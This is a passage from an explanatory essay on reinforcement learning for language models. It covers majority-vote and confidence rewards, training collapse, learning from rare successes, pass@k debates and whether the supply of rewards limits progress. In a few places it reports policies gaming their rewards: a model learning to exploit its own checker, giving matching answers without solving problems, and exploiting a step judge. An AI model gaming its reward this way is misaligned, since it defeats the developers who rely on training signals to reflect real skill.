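| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6%, 10.0% | 26.8%, 35.0% |

The gains carried over to tests that the policy had not trained on. But gains were smaller on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of five difficulty levels of a mathematics test, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. The average answer on the easiest level also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so part of the gain may have come from more answers finishing within the limit.

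The vote on AIME was right on only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit", because when the voted answer is wrong, a different wrong answer still correctly gets 0. They see it as an important reason why the method works, but the 92% overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose that two of eight rollouts answer 15, one gives the correct answer, 12, and the other five give five different wrong answers. Five of the eight rewards are correct. Yet the update reinforces the wrong answer 15, whose two rollouts each get an advantage of +1.73, and discourages the correct rollout, which gets −0.58, the same as the other five wrong ones.

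More votes don't fix a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. One is the luck of a small sample, and the other is a policy whose most probable answer is wrong. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that one rollout is correct. With *m* votes and a margin γ,

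$$\rho \ge \tfrac12+\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{wrong key}) \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}, \qquad \rho \le \tfrac12-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{wrong key}) \ge 1-e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

If each rollout is correct with probability 0.4, a majority vote of 11 rollouts is right about 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Even a unanimous vote can be wrong, and Wang and colleagues say that a developer generally can't identify such cases without outside supervision. Their method reduces only the harm from small samples. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, which helps when the vote is split but not when the rollouts strongly agree on a wrong answer.

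### Rewarding confidence

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards need only the probabilities that the policy gives to tokens. He and colleagues compare four of them:

| Reward | Formula for an answer of *T* tokens | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t)$ | A high probability for the whole answer |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac1T \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$ | A high average log-probability per token |
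| Token-level entropy | $-\frac1T \sum_{t} H(\pi_\theta^t)$ | Few plausible choices at each token |
| Self-certainty | $\frac1T \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta^t)$ | Predictions far from an even spread |

In the formulas, $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token *t* of its answer, and $\pi_\theta^t$ is its probability distribution over all possible tokens at that position, given everything before it. *H* is the entropy of that distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability, and *U* is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) mathematically analyzes a closely related reward, the log-probability of the whole answer.

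Small differences between these formulas matter in training. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their average log-probability is −0.34. Adding seven filler tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, lowers the product to 0.34 but raises the average to −0.11. Rewarding the product therefore favours short answers, while rewarding the average favours padding with predictable text, regardless of whether the answer is right.

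### Setting its own questions

In *R-Zero*, a model also writes the questions. One copy, the challenger, proposes a question, and another, the solver, answers it several times. The most common answer serves as the key, and the solver trains on it as in TTRL. The challenger earns the most when the solver is least certain. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the key, a reward of this kind is

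$$r_{\text{challenger}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

If a question is attempted eight times, the challenger gets a reward of 1 when four answers agree, 0.5 when six agree and 0 when all eight agree. A second term in the reward discourages repetitive questions.

Absolute Zero had a similar loop, but Python supplied the correct answers. In R-Zero, nothing outside the model checks the answer key, and the challenger looks for questions on which about half the solver's answers disagree with it. The key is more likely to be wrong on those questions than on questions that are easy for the solver.

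Later systems have brought back outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human questions into the solver's training. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses no human-written training questions, but it produces its questions and answers with an external search tool.

### Why the majority answer takes over

He and colleagues show mathematically what a majority-vote reward does to a single question. Suppose training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy, $\pi_k$. The best possible policy is then

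$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Rollouts with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probabilities are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. The others have a reward of 0 and are multiplied by 1. Everything is then rescaled to add up to 1. If the majority answer had a share *p* before the step, its new share *p′* satisfies

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

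Each full step thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1, the factor is 2.72, and a majority answer that starts with a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three steps. This happens whether or not the answer is right. If the correct answer started at 0.30, its share would drop to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03 over the same steps.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

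- The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update raises its share by at least some minimum fraction of a full step.

The share of the majority answer then approaches 1, and the remainder shrinks geometrically, eventually by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each full step. In the limit, the policy gives only the answer that won the first vote:

$$\pi_\infty(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y' \text{ with the first majority answer}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} & \text{if } y \text{ has the first majority answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

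Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training. He et al. call this *sharpening*, because training concentrates probability on what was already most likely. They tested it on four problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

The result depends on measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy at every step. If the reference copy stayed fixed, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. A fixed reference offers little protection in practice, because developers use a very small β or none. He and colleagues tried β = 0.005, which makes the factor $e^{200}$, and it delayed training failure by only about 40 steps. They only sketch a proof that the argument extends to most confidence rewards.

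### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on the true answers. At first, training with majority votes matched or beat training with true answers on three competition tests. Then the accuracy of the model trained with majority votes fell while its reward kept rising.

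They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts for all five rewards (majority voting and the four confidence rewards). Nearly every setting eventually failed. Combining the most stable choices delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. More rollouts made training collapse sooner. With 32 per question it collapsed within 180 steps, while with 8 or fewer it lasted a full pass without collapsing. More votes make the majority more reliable, but apparently they also make training move towards it faster.

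The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. The probability reward led to very short answers, and both entropy rewards led to repetition, much as one would expect from the example with filler tokens.

Sharpening doesn't fully explain a collapse. If training only strengthened the first majority answer to each question, accuracy on the training problems would end up equal to the accuracy of the first vote, which is usually higher than that of a single answer. But in some of the runs, the share of correct rewards eventually fell below 1%, so the majority answers must have changed for the worse, which breaks the theorem's first assumption. Presumably, the policy learned to give matching answers without solving the problems, and this behavior spread from one question to the next.

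Training on some questions can also improve a model's answers to others. He and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B after TTRL with the original model's majority vote over 1,024 answers. A single answer from the trained model was right 68.1% of the time, against 50.8% for the vote. (They say the test was AIME 2024, but 68.1% is the score Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.) If training had only made the model favor its original majority answer to each question, it could not have beaten the vote, so the gains must have spread between questions.

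Using the trajectory-level entropy reward, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, the model just became more confident in its original answer, whether it was right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

### When it is safe to use

Majority-vote training stayed stable for all 600 steps with 32 or 128 training problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. When He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and the runs with 512 always did.

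Their explanation is that a policy can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps of training on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half the value with 512 problems. This would also explain why TTRL works on AIME, which has 30 problems. In a direct comparison, training on the 40 problems of one competition improved accuracy on that competition and a second one without collapse, while accuracy rose and then fell when training on the 17,000 problems.

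So self-generated rewards are useful for a final step of adjusting a model to a small set of questions, but much less useful as a replacement for the huge collections of tasks that developers buy, because adding tasks made the training fail.

How soon a model collapses could help a developer choose which model to train. He and colleagues trained seven models on majority-vote rewards and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of each model's rewards were correct. The models that took longest to reach that point also gained most from ordinary training on true answers. Running this test on all seven took about one-sixth of the tokens needed to train them with true answers.

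All the models in these experiments were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The evidence on the effect of size is mixed. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models generally gained more, up to 32 billion parameters, but in He and colleagues' longer runs the larger models collapsed sooner. A frontier model's majority answers would be correct more often at the start, but the model might also find ways sooner to make its answers agree.

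### Wrong and random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is wrong. He et al. selected 32 problems on which a model's majority answer was wrong, then rewarded the model for giving those answers. After 100 steps, its majority answer was still wrong on every training problem, but its accuracy on two competitions had risen. In a smaller test, they trained on six problems one at a time, mostly rewarding wrong answers, and the model began to correctly answer two unrelated problems it had been getting wrong.

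Random rewards can apparently help too. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites a 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*, which argues that models can improve from signals unrelated to the task. A random reward contains no information about which answer is right, so it can't have taught the model any mathematics.

One possible cause is the clip that limits each update. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to exceed 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never applies to it. Random updates could therefore strengthen the policy's existing tendencies. If those include good reasoning that the model uses only some of the time, accuracy rises.

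Training can also teach a policy to finish its answer and use the expected format, even when the reward is wrong. The model may also have seen the test questions during pretraining, and training may make it more likely to recall the answers. Wang and colleagues mention studies that raise this concern. The effect seems to vary between model families, and He and colleagues found that Qwen models withstood majority-vote training better than Llama models.

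These results make small gains hard to interpret. If a wrong or random reward produces much of the same improvement, the model already had the ability and did not learn it from the reward. This applies to rewards based on true answers as well as self-generated ones, at least in short runs on small models. A fair test of a new reward should include a random reward for comparison.

### Sharpening compared with true answers

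Mittal and colleagues tested whether all reinforcement learning on language models is just sharpening, in which case good rewards would hardly matter. They trained three small models with the same algorithm and two different rewards. One reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The other was the log-probability that the original model gave to the response, which produces only sharpening. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved in one attempt.

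| Test and model | Before training | Sharpening, best checkpoint | Sharpening, end of training | True answers, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama 3.2 3B | 38.2 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5 3B | 58.3 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3 4B | 29.5 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3 4B | 27.6 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| HMMT 2025, Qwen3 4B | 9.4 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

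Training with true answers gave better results on every test and stayed stable. Sharpening improved results at first but then made them much worse. To stop at the best checkpoint, a developer needs problems with known answers, so even the results in the middle column depend on some outside supervision.

The sharpening reward rose throughout, so the collapse was not a failure to optimise. The main cause was that every extra token lowers the probability of a response, which makes the highest-scoring responses very short. When Mittal and colleagues scored responses of a fixed length, Qwen2.5 3B finished at 60.0% instead of 19.6%. Training on true answers with the same fixed length reached 65.8%. This difference of about six points is a better estimate of what the true answers added than the much larger difference in the table.

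On easier problems, sharpening can provide nearly all the benefit of training on true answers. *Beam search*, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones, sharpens a model's output without training. With beam search, Qwen2.5 3B solved 69.2% of MATH-500, more than it solved after training on true answers. But on the harder HMMT problems, beam search lowered Qwen3 4B's score from 9.4% to 6.7%. Choosing the most probable answer works well only when the model is usually right.

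The comparison shows that true answers add something that confidence can't, and that sharpening without training stops helping on hard problems, where developers most need a substitute for people. It doesn't prove that true answers create new abilities. With 16 attempts per problem, Qwen3 4B solved 45.6% of AIME 2024 at least once before training and 66.7% after training on true answers, but the best sharpening checkpoint also reached 60.0%. The confidence reward in this comparison is one of the least stable of its kind, and majority voting might have done better.

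### Checking arithmetic

He and colleagues found one self-generated reward that kept working. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 45, one solution is (7 + 8) × 3. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution and then, following a separate prompt, checked whether it used each number exactly once and equalled the target. The reward was the model's own verdict, true or false.

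Both models did much better with this reward than with the trajectory-level entropy reward. Around step 200, the checker's verdicts became less accurate as the policy started to exploit it. Their accuracy then recovered but settled only somewhere above 50%. The share of puzzles that the policy really solved kept rising. A 1.7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model started at over 60% on new puzzles and finished at over 80%. It worked with both checking prompts tested, while the base model of the same size worked with only one.

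The same model produces and judges the solution, but its judgement depends on more than the policy's confidence. Suppose the target is 45 and the policy almost always answers (8 × 7) − 3. A majority vote or a measure of confidence would reward that answer. To check it, the model has to calculate the result, 53, and compare it with the target. Because the target and the rules come from the puzzle, the check can contradict the policy's most common answer. Checking a sum is also much easier than finding the right combination. DeepSeekMath-V2 relied on the same generation-verification gap for proofs, although mathematicians first had to help train the verifier.

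Many problems don't contain what is needed to check an answer. Suppose a model answers 12 to a competition problem about how many ways some tiles can be arranged. The problem doesn't include the correct count, so checking the answer may mean solving the problem again. If the same model does this, it only produces another answer that could also be wrong.

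## What can be learned from a reward that the model almost never earns?

Even a perfect grader can't help a policy that always fails, since a group whose rewards are all 0 gives GRPO no learning signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task far too hard for the model. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps, and the model learned nothing.

Tasks that a model almost never solves are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 32 attempts at each of about 17,000 mathematics problems that developers use for training. It solved fewer than half of them even once. Many training recipes drop problems that the model fails on every attempt, which saves compute but leaves the hardest problems unused.

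### The odds of a useful group

If the success rate is *p*, a group of *G* rollouts contains both right and wrong answers with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The amount of information in a pass-or-fail reward also depends on *p*. One *bit* is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely than the other, the average information is lower:

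$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with mixed results | Groups of 64 with mixed results | Information per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 0.081 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 0.011 bits |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 0.0015 bits |

Larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a success. At a success rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 1,000 rollouts on average to get a mixed group, whether they are split into 125 groups of 8 or 16 groups of 64. A lone success gets an advantage of +7.9 in a group of 64, compared with +2.65 in a group of 8. These figures assume a perfect grader. When successes are this rare, even a small rate of false positives would produce more false successes than real ones.

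Most of the information comes from the rare successes. When the model succeeds on 0.1% of rollouts, a failure provides only about 0.0014 bits, because it was almost certain, while a success provides about 10. On average, it takes 88 rollouts to get one bit. If each rollout runs for three hours, that is over 260 hours of computing per bit, and the first success takes 3,000 hours on average. The developer can run the rollouts in parallel but still has to pay for all of them.

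### Ord's comparison with pretraining

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025), an essay by Toby Ord, compares these amounts with what a model learns from each token in pretraining. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. But a model that has read a lot of text can predict most tokens fairly well, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. As a rough check, Ord assumes GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. That also comes to about 3 bits per token.

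A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition problem, so it received less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a rollout needs a million tokens of output. Pretraining on a million tokens provides about 3 million bits, roughly three million times as much information for the same amount of computing. That ratio assumes a success rate of 50%. At 0.1%, it is 88 times larger, or more than 200 million to one.

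Ord does not conclude that reinforcement learning fails, because the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, partial marks can carry more than one bit, and much of the text on the internet is of little value. Ord guesses that the drawback is narrower learning. A model in pretraining picks up Ming dynasty politics along with programming, but reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills that developers chose to train. If so, new models should surprise their developers less often with abilities they were not trained for.

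Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning produces the same gain as 100 times more compute when the model answers. Low information per rollout can explain only part of this difference. If reinforcement learning needed a million times more compute at every level of ability, progress would start later, but each tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same gain. That gain does shrink if rollouts get longer as tasks get harder, because each rollout then takes more compute and still gives at most 1 bit. The evidence for the estimate is thin, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out.

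### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning often works quickly in practice. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a model can go from barely managing a task to near-perfect results in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and gains can be visible after ten. The essay argues that this is because the reward measures exactly what the developer wants, while most next tokens have little to do with whether a task succeeds. In principle, 20 bits are enough to pick one strategy out of a million. If the model learned those strategies in pretraining, it only has to find out which one to use.

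As evidence, the essay notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts provides far more bits per token than reinforcement learning but improves the model less. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because reinforcement learning also uses the failed rollouts, which this kind of fine-tuning leaves out.

This defence of reinforcement learning works only if the starting model sometimes succeeds. A few bits are enough to select a strategy but too few to teach a language. Developers therefore add *mid-training* before reinforcement learning, training the model to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want. The essay describes the industry's current plan as collecting human data on every economically valuable task, or collecting enough examples of human exploration that models learn how to explore. Mid-training on this data raises the success rate by adding human input at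 an earlier stage.

A success rate near zero can also rise. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the policy gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, too rarely to be useful for training. If practice on shorter tasks raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will complete the long task 12% of the time, and more than 60% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures.

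### Rewards for single steps

A developer can also reward each correct step, so that a solution with nine good steps and a bad tenth earns some reward. OpenAI tried this in 2023 with PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgements on single steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. It covered about 75,000 solutions, with an average of more than ten judgements each. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues used these judgements to train a reward model that chose the best of many solutions. Its choice was correct on 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

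*Math-Shepherd*, a method from later that year, labels steps automatically. A model completes the solution several times from each step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer. This requires only an answer key, but like the final reward, it provides little information when the model rarely succeeds. When the success rate is 0.1%, nearly all completions from the early steps fail, so those steps almost always score 0, whether they are good or bad.

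*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested several methods on a task that involves finding a path through a graph. The methods included more frequent rewards, incentives for varied answers and better ways of crediting individual steps. None worked if the starting model never produced a correct answer.

A trained model can judge steps without needing a correct completion. DeepSeek tried this for R1 and gave it up because steps are hard to define and check, and because the policy learns to exploit the judge. Partial rewards are possible for programs, but Zhao notes that someone has to design them for each domain.

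### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues also found that encouraging exploration wasn't enough. A bonus for less predictable tokens made the policy's output increasingly random without solving more problems, and rewarding groups for containing at least one success did worse than ordinary training. Their own method, POPE, gives the policy the beginning of a human-written solution:

1. For each hard problem, the researchers try openings of different lengths from the written solution and keep the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution.
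2. The policy trains on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening. It has to continue from the opening but is never trained to reproduce it.

Practice at finishing a solution from a given opening can improve attempts made without the opening. Suppose the policy finds the key idea on its own in 2% of rollouts and can finish from there 5% of the time, for a success rate of 0.1%. If practice with the opening raises that 5% to 60%, the success rate without it rises to 1.2%, and the share of groups of eight rollouts with both successes and failures rises from 0.8% to 9%.

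The policy also revisits earlier steps as it reasons, so it practises reasoning it could have reached without the hint. When Qu and colleagues told the policy not to restate or rework any of the hint, it solved more problems with hints but fewer without them.

The chosen problems were ones that the starting model had failed 128 times in a row. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without hints after training, including on HMMT, a hard competition that was not used in training.

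| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| The same, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| The same, with hints for the hard ones | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |

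Ordinary reinforcement learning did surprisingly well when the model trained only on hard problems. A model that has failed a problem 128 times may still have a small chance of solving it, and one success can be enough for it to start learning. The results on the hard problems may overstate what the model learned, because it trained on them and could have memorised some answers. HMMT is a better test, and hints added almost seven points there when the model trained only on hard problems.

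Human solutions were much more useful as starting points than as text to imitate. Imitating them made the model worse at HMMT. Related methods turn human solutions into plans or subgoals, or change how much of the solution they give the policy as training proceeds.

All of these methods need something like a worked solution to each problem. Most collections of mathematics problems include worked solutions, but unsolved problems have none. Qu and colleagues add that some problems require knowledge the model doesn't have, in which case a hint may not help.

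### Easier tasks first

In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, the remedy that worked was adding easier examples to the training set. The model eventually solved the hard version of the task, which it had never solved before, without any change to the training algorithm. Qu and colleagues, however, found that adding 1,000 easy problems cut the success rate on hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. They attribute the drop to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving the tasks that already earn rewards at the expense of those that don't.

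The difference probably depends on how closely the easy and hard tasks are related. The same procedure finds a path through a small graph or a large one, while two competition problems may have little in common. Qu and colleagues tested this by training on one hard problem and one easy one. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, and an unrelated easy problem slowed it down a lot.

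A program can measure how hard tasks are by counting the policy's successes, so people don't have to rank them. But someone still has to supply easier tasks that require the right skill. Software can generate any number of smaller graphs, but it's less clear what an easier version of a research project would be, or who would write its answer key.

### Written feedback

Zhao notes that a pass-or-fail reward does not show where or why a program failed. A comment such as "line 40 fails on an empty list" shows both. At Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, a 50-token comment could carry 150 bits, though some of those would concern only its wording. A developer can show the policy its failed attempt and the comment, let it try again, and then train it to produce the corrected answer without the comment. This way, the policy can learn even when every first attempt fails.

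Compilers already produce some of this feedback automatically, such as a type error that identifies the line and the mismatch. But a program can compile and still do the wrong thing, and explaining a deeper mistake takes a person or model that understands the task. Ye and Benton found that critiques were far more useful than scores for training a grader, but they needed a stronger model to write them. On tasks at the limit of human ability, people face the same difficulty in writing critiques as in giving scores.

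### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

These remedies would matter less if reinforcement learning could only bring out what a model already knew. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct:

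$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their starting models when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

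Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, so guessing alone doesn't explain its success. On the AIME competition, the trained model solved almost no problems that the starting model couldn't. But training a small model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 improved its results however many attempts it was allowed. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable, while learning from a stronger model can add new ones.

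Training can raise a model's average success rate and still lose rare solutions. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training on other problems lowers its success rate on this one to 0.1%, that chance drops to 23%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones be treated as separate goals, because a single reward for correct answers mixes them together.

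The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that a fall in the total number of problems a model can solve can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter model. The model became able to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Some of these changes could be due to chance. Most of the loss came late in training. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

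Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems for which all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would have provided no learning signal from these groups, so they instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the group. This pushed the policy away from its recent mistakes. The method needs an answer key but no hints. It doesn't point the policy towards a solution, so it helps only if the policy is likely to try a correct answer among the remaining possibilities.

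The full method also uses problems that the policy sometimes solves, and gives them less weight the more often the policy succeeds. On AIME 2025, the model trained this way reached a pass@256 of 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the starting model and 46.7% after GRPO. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain over the starting model is three problems.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, obtained a similar result by choosing different training problems for a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved within 128 attempts.

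| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

The gains from hard problems are small, and the researchers had removed the problems that the model still couldn't solve after training. The clearest result came from training four times as long on hard problems, which lowered overall pass@128 but steadily raised it on problems that the starting model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve old ones. Nguyen and colleagues think this explains why long training expanded what a model could do on unfamiliar puzzles in studies such as *ProRL* (2025), since a model that solves few problems at the start has little to forget.

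Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reach a conclusion closer to Yue and colleagues', though training improved their model's accuracy even with many attempts. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first try and from 94.5% to 96.9% within 256 tries. They also found that signs of reasoning mistakes in the model's internal activity became no easier to detect during training. The starting score of 94.5% shows that the model could already solve nearly all the problems within 256 tries, but it can't explain the extra 2.4 points.

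The tests of coverage can't distinguish a missing ability from a rare one, because a model with a success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Most of these experiments also used small models and mathematics problems with short answers. The distinction between missing and rare abilities matters less on long tasks. In the 20-step example, the starting model could already do every step, so one could describe the whole improvement as making existing abilities more reliable. Yet the model went from finishing the task once in a million attempts to about once in eight.

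## Does the dependence limit further progress?

Models improved quickly throughout 2026, so the need for rewards from people and stronger models hasn't stopped progress, but it could still limit it in less obvious ways. Models might level off near the ability of the people who grade them, or improve more slowly than they would with an unlimited supply of good tasks. They might also improve more in mathematics and programming than in areas where quality is a matter of judgement.

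### Is there a ceiling at human level?

If human judgement capped what training can achieve, scores would flatten near expert level in fields where people judge the work and keep rising in fields where a program does. Scores did keep rising in mathematics. In autumn 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, confirmed the results.

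Scores judged by people have not flattened at expert level either. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts compare a model's answer with another expert's. Kourabi and Patel report that by January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, matched or beat the expert in about 71% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so the model may have won fewer than half outright.

Researchers have also begun to measure judgement in AI research itself. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models choose a series of experiments on eight open-ended problems, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute counts as having twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. Some problems had only two human attempts to set the standard, so a larger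 group of experts might have set a higher one.

Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's in real research sessions. According to gentic.news, Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

None of this rules out a limit at a higher level of capability. Because of the generation-verification gap, human judgement would limit progress only once experts could no longer tell a model's work from something better. *TasteVal* can't detect such a limit because the outcomes of the experiments determine its scores. On GDPval, scores would stop rising at the limit, but they could also stop rising because the model had stopped improving.

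### Is progress slower than it would otherwise be?

AI progress has sped up by the broadest measures, whereas a growing shortage of rewards should have slowed it. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two years before. The change roughly coincided with developers' turn to reinforcement learning.

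The pace seems to have picked up again since. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

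The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the most likely to have good graders. Progress on legal strategy or essay writing could have stalled without changing the estimate much. A rising trend also can't show how fast progress would have been with more tasks. Anthropic's pace could have doubled and still be half of what unlimited rewards would allow.

METR's staff saw relevant data, including internal figures on reinforcement learning and on the compute used in each domain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the staff found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff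 had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR examined the supply of tasks as a bottleneck, or how close it came to limiting progress.

### Do the gains flatten without new tasks?

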